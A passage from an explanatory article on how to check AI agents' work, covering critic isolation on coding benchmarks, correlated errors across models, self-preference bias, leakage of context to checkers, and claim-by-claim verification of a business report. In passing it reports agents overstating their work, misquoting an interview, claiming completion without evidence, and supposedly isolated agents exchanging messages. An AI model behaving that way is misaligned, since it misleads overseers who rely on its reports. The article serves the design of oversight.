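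On Terminal-Bench, critics that read the author agent's reasoning did better than those that didn't. If that reasoning badly misled critics, the ones that read it should have done worse throughout, so the result counts against the view that a checker must never see it. The prompts may have protected these critics by telling them to trust neither the author agent's reasoning nor its reports of success. The subject matter may have helped too, because a critic can test a search pattern by running it, however well the agent argues for it. A critic can run far fewer tests on a claim that emails cut churn, so a persuasive trajectory could do more damage there. This experiment can't settle that, because it contains no such claims.

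The choice of checklist made no clear difference either. Task-first review had the higher gain in three of the four comparisons. But in one of these, on Terminal-Bench with changes only, the claim-guided critic started from a slightly higher baseline and ended with more tasks solved, 62.7% against 62.0%.

### How far the coding result carries

The task sets are small. Zhang and colleagues chose 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and started from 30 for SWE-bench Verified, aiming to cover a range of difficulty. With three attempts per task, one more success raises a model's score by about a percentage point. The gap between having a critic and having none is fairly reliable because it appears in all four designs on both sets, but gaps of a point or two between the designs are too small to rely on.

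SWE-bench Verified also has known flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If a critic finds a real defect in a solution to one of these problems and the author agent fixes it correctly, the score can still stay the same. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

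The larger problem is that the critic differed from the author agents in more than context. It was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which wasn't one of the seven coding models, and it had strict instructions to test every requirement by running something. None of the 17 designs uses the author agent's own model as the critic, in a fresh context with the same instructions. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 5.9 to 9.5 points is due to isolation rather than a different model, a better prompt or the extra work. Song's result for a single model suggests that isolation may account for a modest part of it, but the two sets of tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

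More reviewing helped further on Terminal-Bench. With the claim-guided critic that read only the changes, the share of tasks solved and the cost per attempt were:

| Reviewing | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Two rounds, one critic | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| Up to four rounds, one critic | 66.1% | $0.77 |

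Four critics use less compute than four rounds because the author agent revises the work only once, after receiving all the objections. The averages don't show how much the models differ. After a second round, Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

Extra rounds make the critic slightly less isolated, since it now reads its own earlier checklist and feedback. The prompt tells the critic to use these as a record of what it has covered and not to defer to its earlier verdict. Song's second review in the same session did badly, but it covered an unchanged artifact, whereas a later-round critic usually has revised work to test.

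### How isolation leaks

Even when a harness starts the checker in an empty context, it can pass along the author agent's reasoning, most obviously through a summary. If the author agent writes the checker's instructions, they may read "Please confirm that the report correctly attributes the fall in churn to the welcome emails". This gives the checker the author agent's conclusion and narrows the question. The harness should instead copy the user's request word for word.

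Shared memory has a similar effect. Some agent systems keep notes between sessions so that agents don't start from nothing each time. If the author agent has saved the note "welcome emails cut churn in the third quarter", a checker that loads the same notes will read the author agent's conclusion as background fact.

The artifact can also contain the author agent's remarks about its own work. For example, the agent may write "tested, works" in a code comment or in the description of a set of changes. Zhang and colleagues told their claim-guided critics to treat such remarks as hypotheses and try to refute them. In business files, similar remarks can appear in a spreadsheet's cell notes, the speaker notes under a slide, or a file name like "churn_final_verified".

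A harness can't remove the artifact's persuasive language without changing what the checker is supposed to check. If the churn report has three fluent paragraphs on why the emails worked, even the most isolated checker has to read them. It may help to break the report into bare claims, such as "churn fell from 5% to 4%" and "the emails caused the fall", and have the checker test those before it reads the prose. The author agent shouldn't write that list, for the same reason it shouldn't write the checker's instructions.

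Earlier verdicts can also leak to the checking agent. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only agreed with them. The account comes from an earlier preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, and Song advises against relying on its conclusions, but it is consistent with the general concern about leakage.

A checking agent may also find material in the file system that it wasn't meant to see. In the same paper, one of the outside reviewers ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. The reviewer may have had access to the list of planted errors. None of its findings mentions the list, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the reviewer never read it. In the experiments with several critics, Zhang and colleagues ran the critics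 one after another in the same sandbox without showing them one another's assessments. But the critics were allowed to leave test scripts in a temporary folder, so a later critic could have found an earlier one's work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, so a company has to enforce isolation through access rights and then check that it holds. It can log the complete text that reaches the checker and every file the checker opens. It can also plant a harmless marker in the author agent's conversation, such as an invented campaign called "Blue Heron", and search the checker's findings for the name. If the name appears, information is leaking. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the checker may have read the name without using it.

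### When the checker knows too little

Any input the harness withholds from the checker may contain the answer to an objection the checker raises. Suppose the manager asked for churn among paying customers only. A checker that sees the report but not the request may object that the report leaves out people on free trials. The objection is reasonable given what the checker saw, but the request already answers it, and somebody has to take the time to dismiss it.

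Song's figures don't show this disadvantage. Reviewers that saw only the artifact reported an average of 3.1 findings per artifact that matched no planted error, and reviewers that also had the request reported 3.2. Song found that the request didn't help even with missing content, where it ought to help most. Reviewers that had the request caught 13% of those errors, against 19% for reviewers without it. In Song's later tests with three reviewers from other developers, withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, but Song didn't test whether these differences were more than chance.

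This is weak evidence for withholding the request from a checking agent in a company. Song planted the errors in finished artifacts that the model had written from fixed prompts, such as a date calculator or a tutorial on a well-known tool. Such prompts contain little information that would answer a checker's objection. A manager's request often includes many special conditions. A report that ignores one of them is wrong, but an agent that reads only the report can't detect the error. All four of Zhang's critics read the task because they had to decide whether the work met it.

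The original request may not be enough either. If the manager wrote in the seventh message that the finance team's definition of churn applies, a checker that sees only the first message will treat the author agent's use of that definition as an error. A harness could pass on all of the manager's messages and none of the author agent's replies. This keeps the requirements and removes most of the persuasion, although the manager's messages may repeat claims that the author agent persuaded the manager to accept.

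An isolated checker also tends not to check claims it has no means of testing. Song had fresh sessions of a model review drafts of Song's own paper. One session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later session found those when asked to verify the references.

For business work, a sensible default is to start the checker with the artifact, the user's own messages and direct access to the data. The checker could record its findings first, then read the author agent's claims and trajectory and say which objections they answer. The harness would keep both versions, so a manager could see whether the checker dropped an objection because the trajectory contained a query that settled it, or only because it contained a good explanation. None of Zhang's four critic designs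 works in these two stages, so the idea is untested, and it would add to the cost of each review.

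## Choosing the model that checks

A checking agent that runs on the author agent's model has the same knowledge and the same errors from training, even in a fresh session. A model from another developer was trained differently and may have knowledge the author agent's model lacks, but it may also be worse at checking.

### Why a fresh session can repeat a mistake

A model chooses each token partly at random, so two sessions can answer the same question differently. Some errors come from this randomness, and a second session will often avoid them. Others come from what the model learned and recur across sessions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds on trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they had the same model answer the question 15 more times, and called the error "self-consistent" if every answer meant the same as the original.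 Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So when a stronger model makes an error, a fresh session is more likely to repeat it.

Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on Fermi estimation, working out a rough figure for an unfamiliar quantity. The errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with about 0.59 for answers from two different models (1 means that errors move in step and 0 that they are unrelated). Repeated answers scattered at random around the model's average for a question, but that average was often wrong. If a model's guesses at the size of a market centre on twice the true figure, asking again mostly produces another number near that.

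Some builders keep one model and vary the instructions. *Why consensus is not verification* (Engelland, 2026) describes Adrian and Elara, two AI advisors that Zafar Khan of Thomson Reuters built on the same model with different analytical frameworks. They reached different conclusions about a deal by Eaton Corp., but Engelland warns that they still share the model's blind spots. Song compared changing the role with changing the model in a small security audit, in which three models each reviewed two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Reviews by one model in different roles shared 23% of their findings, while reviews by different models in the same role shared 15%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, so some of the extra variety may be false alarms.

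A different model can avoid some of the mistakes that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This figure overstates the benefit of using a different model, because Llama3.1-70B is much larger and because errors it made in most but not all of its answers weren't counted.

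But some errors remain whichever model is used. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all 67 got the same 17 of the 330 problems wrong. Changing the model also can't make up for missing information. If the customer database has no record of which customers received the welcome emails, no model can work out from it whether the emails helped.

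### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the author's model and the checker's model each judge a share *p* of claims wrongly when working alone. Score each model 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right. Each score then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two scores is the probability that both are wrong minus *p*². The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives:

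P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* gives the fraction of the author's errors that the checker would also make, *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 10% and unrelated errors (*r* = 0), both models are wrong on 1% of claims, so the checker shares 10% of the author's errors. At *r* = 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of claims, so the checker shares 55% of the author's errors.

| Correlation *r* | Author's errors that the checker shares | Chance that a claim is wrong after the checker agrees with it |
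|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

Before any check, a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. Agreement from an independent checker would cut that to about 1%, but if the two models' errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, agreement only cuts it to 6%. Engelland writes that when AI advisors agree, "that's your green light", which seems to conflict with the same article's warning about correlated errors.

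The table assumes that the checker misses every error it shares with the authoring model and catches all the others. In practice, a checker that would have guessed wrong may still find the mistake once it queries the database. A checker that would have answered correctly may also accept a wrong claim because the report is persuasive. The two models can also be wrong in different ways. If true churn is 5%, the authoring model reports 4% and the checker calculates 6%, the checker flags the discrepancy and someone rechecks the number, even though the checker's own figure is no more accurate.

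### How correlated the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using more than 350 models in total. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

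These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not values of *r*, but they do help with the assumption above. If the HELM figure held in the example with *r* = 0.5, the checker would repeat 33% of the author's errors exactly and make a different mistake on another 22%.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and more than 5 points more often with a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy. Choosing a model from a different vendor also does not guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

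Newer models look similar. Among 15 current models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. On the standard mix, the correlation was 0.53 for two models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. With *p* = 10%, using a checker from another family would reduce the shared errors from 58% to 51% on the standard mix, but only from 46% to 44% on the harder test. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports a wider gap, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The within-family figures in both studies compare different models, though, and two sessions of the same model should share more errors.

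In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models on a task closer to checking, judging which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one set of 400 pairs of replies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong in 64% of cases, close to the 60% that the formula gives for their error rate. Across all six leading models, the error correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so changing providers made no visible difference. The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07. Some of the leading models' shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on those.

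Evidence from work closer to business judgement is older or narrower. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to humans too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a company has one model check another's reading of a contract, the two models will probably share many errors.

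### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own text above equally good text from other sources. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that three models could distinguish their own text from others' better than chance. When they trained a model further to be better or worse at recognising its own text, its self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion.

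Later researchers doubted how much of this preference was bias, since a model that writes better answers than its rivals is right to prefer its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that the early tests did not separate justified preference from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) says that many of those tests covered few models or took the judges from the same pool as the models being judged.

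Two newer tests address the quality problem and still find a bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, so they knew which outputs had failed. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed requirement when the output was their own. At that rate, a judge that wrongly passes 20 of 100 failures in other models' work would pass more than 30 of 100 in its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' ranking of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did.

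Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of that bias. The judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they know who wrote it. A fresh session can't remove that preference, because it comes with the model. Better instructions may reduce it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that scoring several dimensions separately cut the bias by 31.5% on average. That study also counts it as self-preference bias when a model marks its own work down.

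The largest comparison of checkers on their own and others' work supports the same conclusion. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems in nine sets of tasks and judge their own and one another's solutions. They measured the benefit of checking as "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If 70% of a model's solutions are correct and 85% of the solutions the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked models from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own.

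Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but gained nothing extra from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% from two older families. The gains from checking were larger for mathematics and logic than for factual knowledge, where a checker needs to know much the same facts as the model that wrote the answer. All the models were openly available and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

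### Outside reviewers on the same artifacts

Song's experiment also allows a direct comparison between a fresh session of the model that wrote the artifacts and a different model. Claude reviewed the 30 artifacts in four ways, and three outside models each reviewed them with and without the original request, for a total of 900 review sessions. The outside models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's cheaper, lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Excluding 14 failed sessions and the run of doubtful origin leaves 856 sessions.

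When every reviewer saw only the artifact, the averages were:

| Reviewer in a new session | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author's model) | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the outside reviewers' F1 scores differs significantly from Claude's. Gemini Flash had the highest precision but found the fewest planted errors. When it was also given the original request, its recall fell to 20.0% and its F1 to 24.0%. These results give a company no reason to replace a fresh session of a strong author model with a lightweight outside model.

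The clearer benefit came from combining reviewers. In the first run, Claude's review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). This 14-point gap is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points; *p* = 0.006 after correction for several tests). But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts that allowed this comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 (*p* = 0.18). So the gain over two Claude reviews may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

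The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors. The correlation between their misses, calculated from the counts, is about 0.31.

The better reviewer depended on the type of work, which the averages don't show. On code, Claude's fresh reviews had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%, and all six kinds of outside review beat all four kinds of same-model review. Song suggests that Claude's knowledge of programming patterns helped it on the code, while the tutorials benefited from a reviewer with different expectations. Both explanations are guesses. Each category has only ten artifacts, and Song reports no uncertainty range for these scores.

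Outside reviewers also made mistakes because of gaps in their knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of their false alarms to these gaps, mostly cases where the reviewer said a real tool or feature did not exist. An outside checker could make the same mistake about a product the company launched last month.

These results have serious caveats. Song is the only author, and the same-model reviews come from Song's earlier preprints, which had not been peer-reviewed. Nobody checked the scoring program's matches by hand, and a finding that pointed to the right line could get credit even if it described a different problem. The 56.7% is also among the best results from the available pairings. With other combinations of runs, mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% and Claude pairs from 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on another research group's data, which came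 from early-2024 models, a mixed pair did no better than two same-model reviews.

Song also tested the models outside software by having them check analyses of 12 news articles. Over three reviews, GPT-5.4 found 77% of 43 known errors, Claude 56% and Gemini Flash 51%. In two other exercises, on spikes in farm prices and the dates of recessions, every reviewer was right about every case with a definite answer. The choice of checker probably matters little on problems that easy.

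### Ability or difference

A company that can afford only one checker would ideally pick a model that is both able and different. When it has to trade one against the other, ability seems to matter more. In Song's experiment, the F1 scores of the best and worst outside reviews were 8.3 points apart, while the fresh Claude session lay in between. Tan and colleagues also compared size with difference, by training small error detectors on the internal activity of a second model as it read the answers of Qwen2.5-7B. Their score was the probability that a detector rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one:

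| Second model | Same series as the author | Different series |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.874 |

Using a larger model raised the score by about 0.06, while using one from a different series raised it by at most 0.005. These detectors are not agents that check claims, so the result is only suggestive.

The arithmetic explains why a weak but different model can look better than it is. For models with unequal error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes:

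P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the small open models' errors differed from the leading judges' mainly because there were so many more of them. The small models were wrong on 34% of pairs and the leading judges on about 11%. Out of 1,000 decisions, a leading model would make about 110 errors. A second leading model from another provider would disagree with about 57 of those errors, and a small open model with about 62. But the small model would also dispute about 292 correct decisions, compared with 57 for the second leading model.

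However, a larger or more generally capable model is not always a better checker. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a critic with 8 billion parameters, trained to guide coding agents. With its guidance, two larger agents solved 3.6 and 2.6 percentage points more of their tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that none of ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, reliably told correct programs from wrong ones in the pairs they reviewed. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. A company that switched from the first group to the second would mostly exchange missed errors for false alarms.

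If the author agent runs on a cheap model, a stronger checker is the obvious choice, preferably from another developer. If it already runs on one of the best models, a comparable model from another developer seems better than a fresh session of the same model, because it avoids the worst of self-preference. The expected gain is modest, and Song's results for code lean toward the fresh session. If every affordable model from another developer is clearly weaker, the fresh session is probably safer.

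General rankings are a poor guide to which models are comparable. On one set of programming tasks in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91% and GPT-5.5 solved 72%, though both come from leading developers. A company can test candidate checkers itself on about 50 claims that its author agent is known to have got wrong, mixed with as many correct ones. It would count how many wrong claims each candidate accepts and how many correct ones it disputes. A random sample of 100 past claims would be much less useful, because at an error rate of 10% it would contain only about ten errors.

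## Turning claims into tests

A checking agent can test a statement only if some evidence could refute it. Sentences in business reports often combine a figure, an interpretation and a recommendation, so the checker has to separate them before testing.

Suppose a clothing company owns three brands, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and asks an author agent which one to invest in. The case resembles the one in the consultant study, with made-up brands and figures. The agent has the company's spreadsheets and the transcripts of nine staff interviews, and it writes:

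> We should invest in Birch. Its sales grew 25% last year, faster than the other two brands. Birch's head of retail sees unmet demand for new shops. With the investment, Birch will add $7 million to next year's profit, compared with $5 million for Cedar and $4 million for Alder. By 2030 it will be our most profitable brand.

The checking agent then works through five steps:

1. Split the report into single claims.
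2. List the assumptions that each claim rests on.
3. Write a test for each claim before reading the author agent's reasons for it.
4. Get the evidence from the original source, from the data, or by running a calculation or program.
5. Return "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot confirm" for each claim, with the evidence attached.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested a similar procedure on office work, including banking, law and consulting. Its checkers could open the author's trajectory from the start, so they did not have to write their tests before seeing it.

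### Single claims and hidden assumptions

The sentence about growth contains two claims, since Birch could have grown by 25% while Cedar grew by 30%. A useful rule is to keep splitting a claim as long as one part could be true and another false. Zhang, Han and colleagues also count interpretations and statements that the work meets a requirement as claims, so the report's interpretation of the interview needs a test as much as its figures do.

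The step from the evidence to the recommendation also needs checking, because Birch could be a poor investment even if every figure were right. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes a system for questions that take several searches to answer. The author agent has to split its answer into claims and link each one to a stored source. A verifier opens the full source and checks whether it supports the claim, whether the claims together lead to the answer, and whether the answer fits the question. For a business report, the checker should split the report into claims, because the author agent could leave out a doubtful one.

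The $7 million forecast depends on an assumption that the report doesn't state. The spreadsheet formula behind it multiplies 12 new Birch shops by $0.5 million of profit each and adds $1 million from existing shops. A checker can find such assumptions by asking what would have to happen for the figure to be correct, and by looking for unsourced numbers in formulas. It can do this without reading the author agent's arguments for the 12 shops.

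### Asking without the draft in view

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of answering check questions without access to the draft. In this method, one model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose errors in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft.

In the "joint" version, the model wrote the questions and answers in one pass with the draft still in its context. In the "factored" version, it answered each question in a separate prompt that contained neither the draft nor the other answers. The "factor+revise" version added another prompt for each question, in which the model compared its new answer with the draft. The table shows the results when Meta's Llama 65B wrote short biographies and an automatic fact-checker scored them.

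| Method | Fact-check score | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 points to the joint version's score, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. If the score is roughly the percentage of facts that are correct, factor+revise cut the wrong facts in an average biography from about seven to three or four, while losing about half a correct fact.

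The losses were larger on 56 questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The version that did best on these questions answered all the check questions in one prompt that left out the draft. It cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small, though it is more than a third of the correct names.

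Their results also suggest why splitting helps. Only about 17% of the names in the model's original lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. Open questions also worked slightly better than yes/no questions on a harder set of lists, with 22% of the final names correct compared with 19%. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. So the checker should ask "What were Birch's sales in 2024 and 2025?" rather than "Did Birch's sales grow by 25%?"

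The model in these experiments answered from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the model may therefore confirm a wrong answer, especially in a specialised field. Answering from memory would not work well for Birch, because a company's internal sales figures are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

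Newer systems keep the separate questions but look for the answers outside the model. The physics reviewers in *Solver Agent* (2026) recompute quantities with their own tools. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on mathematically proven software, is stricter. It rejects an agent's evidence about its own work and has a separate agent repeat every check from a clean state.

### Testing the Birch claims

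The spreadsheet shows Birch sales of $36.8 million in 2023, $40 million in 2024 and $46 million in 2025. Growth last year was 46/40 − 1, or 15%. The author agent's 25% is 46/36.8 − 1, which covers two years. Cedar's sales grew from $25 million to $30 million, or 20%, so Birch wasn't the fastest-growing brand either. The checkers in *VeriHarness* had a library of written instructions for errors like these, including an instruction to test whether a growth rate covers the years in its label.

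A recalculation only helps if the checker starts from the right file. Zhang, Han and colleagues give an example in which two of three attempts at a task use a company's revenue from a draft report, 100 million, and the third uses 120 million from the final report. All three give the figure in dollars, but it should be in euros. Recalculating from the draft would only confirm the wrong figure, so a checker has to look at the version history to settle the amount and at the source's metadata to settle the currency.

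Asking the author agent to repeat the work is no substitute for testing its claims. Zhang, Han and colleagues compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, the most common value was right only 47% of the time, although at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases.

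For the interview, the checker opens the transcript. The head of retail said, "Customers keep asking for new shops, but the last two just took sales from our old ones. I wouldn't open more." The author agent used only the first few words. A search would find those words, so the checker has to read the whole answer and decide whether it supports the claim.

To test the assumption about new shops, the checker changes the inputs and recalculates the ranking. Cedar's $5 million is the figure to beat.

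| New Birch shops | Profit per new shop | Profit Birch adds | Brand in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $0.5 million | $7.0 million | Birch |
| 10 | $0.5 million | $6.0 million | Birch |
| 12 | $0.35 million | $5.2 million | Birch |
| 10 | $0.35 million | $4.5 million | Cedar |
| 2 | $0.5 million | $2.0 million | Cedar |

At $0.5 million per shop, Birch comes first only if it opens more than eight shops. It opened two last year. The table shows why changing one assumption at a time can mislead. Birch stays first with two fewer shops or with less profit per shop, but not with both. The interview makes lower profits plausible, since new shops may take sales from old ones. The checker should also vary the assumptions behind Cedar's and Alder's figures, or the test will be harder on the recommended brand than on its rivals.

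The manager then receives a list like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's sales grew 25% last year | Contradicted | Sales rose from $40 million to $46 million, or 15% |
| Birch grew faster than the other two brands | Contradicted | Cedar grew 20% |
| The head of retail sees unmet demand for new shops | Contradicted | The full answer in the transcript |
| Birch will add the most profit next year | Cannot confirm | At $0.5 million per shop, it needs more than eight new shops; it opened two last year |
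| Birch will be the most profitable brand by 2030 | Cannot confirm | The 2030 accounts will settle it |

Zhang, Han and colleagues measured how much such checking can help on five sets of office tasks. They used the same model as author and checker, either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8. Using the checks to choose the best of ten attempts raised the average score by a little over four points over a single attempt, and revising the chosen attempt brought the total gain to more than six. A checker with the same files and tools, but without the procedure or the library of instructions, achieved about half the gain from choosing. This is fairly good evidence that a checking method helps beyond access to files and tools alone. But the full gain required ten attempts at each task, so a company that checks a single report shouldn't expect the same improvement.

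### Verdicts with receipts

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, published in October 2026, contains a detailed test of verdicts with evidence attached. The researchers, from Scale AI and the University of Arizona, built a verifier called Sauron. It judges an agent's finished work against a list of criteria, in four stages:

1. A smaller model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence.
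2. An investigator searches the final files and the trajectory in short extracts. It proposes factual claims and gives the exact location of the source for each.
3. An evidence verifier fetches the cited material. Ordinary software compares exact values, while a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation and sees only the claim and the cited passage.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and a final check accepts it only if the verified claims support it.

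In one example, an agent claimed that it had updated a user's report on savings for a house. Sauron found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report, but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved.

The main test used 100 simulated personal-assistant episodes with a total of 2,586 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 completed all the episodes. Two people graded every criterion and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator then settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. Five verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged the same episodes. The F1 scores measure how well each verifier identified the unmet criteria.

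| Verifier | What it could inspect besides the agent's reply | F1 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the final state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 0.52 | $235 |

Sauron also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models the researchers tried. In a second test, they inserted faults into the records of other episodes and kept a clean version of each. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Even with the full trajectory, Autorubric caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

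Removing the trajectory from Sauron lowered its F1 by 0.15, while removing the verification of each claim lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. So finding the right evidence mattered far more than rechecking it, at least with a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results cover one author agent and one kind of work. The researchers compared their own system with others, mostly in default settings. People led the writing of the criteria, so the test doesn't show how well a model can split a report into claims.

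Sauron also has only two verdicts, "met" and "unmet". If it runs out of budget before settling a criterion, it returns "unmet" with a marker for missing evidence. That makes sense for grading, but a manager might read "unmet" next to the 2030 forecast as "wrong".

### Fixing the evidence in advance

A checker needs a set standard of evidence before it starts, or it may lower the standard to fit what it finds. In *Correct Is Not Governed* (August 2026), Salas argues that a second model call doesn't become an independent verifier just by reflecting on the work. It needs a "frozen evidence contract" (a fixed statement of what counts as proof), access to outside evidence, a permanent record of failed attempts, and the authority to stop a task from closing.

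Salas tested this on the paperwork for taking on a new supplier. A small model, Phi-4, produced a correct plan with six obligations and reviewed it. The required evidence for one obligation, a data-processing agreement, was then missing. Without an outside check, the workflow accepted its own claim that the task was complete in all three runs. The self-review had improved the plan but couldn't prove that anyone had carried it out. Salas's system, Matrix, kept the task open in all three runs. When Salas allowed a retry, Matrix requested the missing evidence and closed the task only after checking a countersigned agreement.

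For Birch, the contract might require final accounts for any sales figure, the speaker's full answer for any interview claim, and signed leases for planned shops. If the author agent wrote a memo saying that 12 shops were "on track", the memo would not count as proof under the contract. Unless the checker had the authority to hold the report back, the report would go to the board even if the checker pointed this out.

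A fixed rule can also make a system return "cannot confirm" when a model would not do so on its own. In 12 runs where a required type of policy document was missing, Phi-4 never proposed passing the case to a person, but Matrix did every time because its rule required the document.

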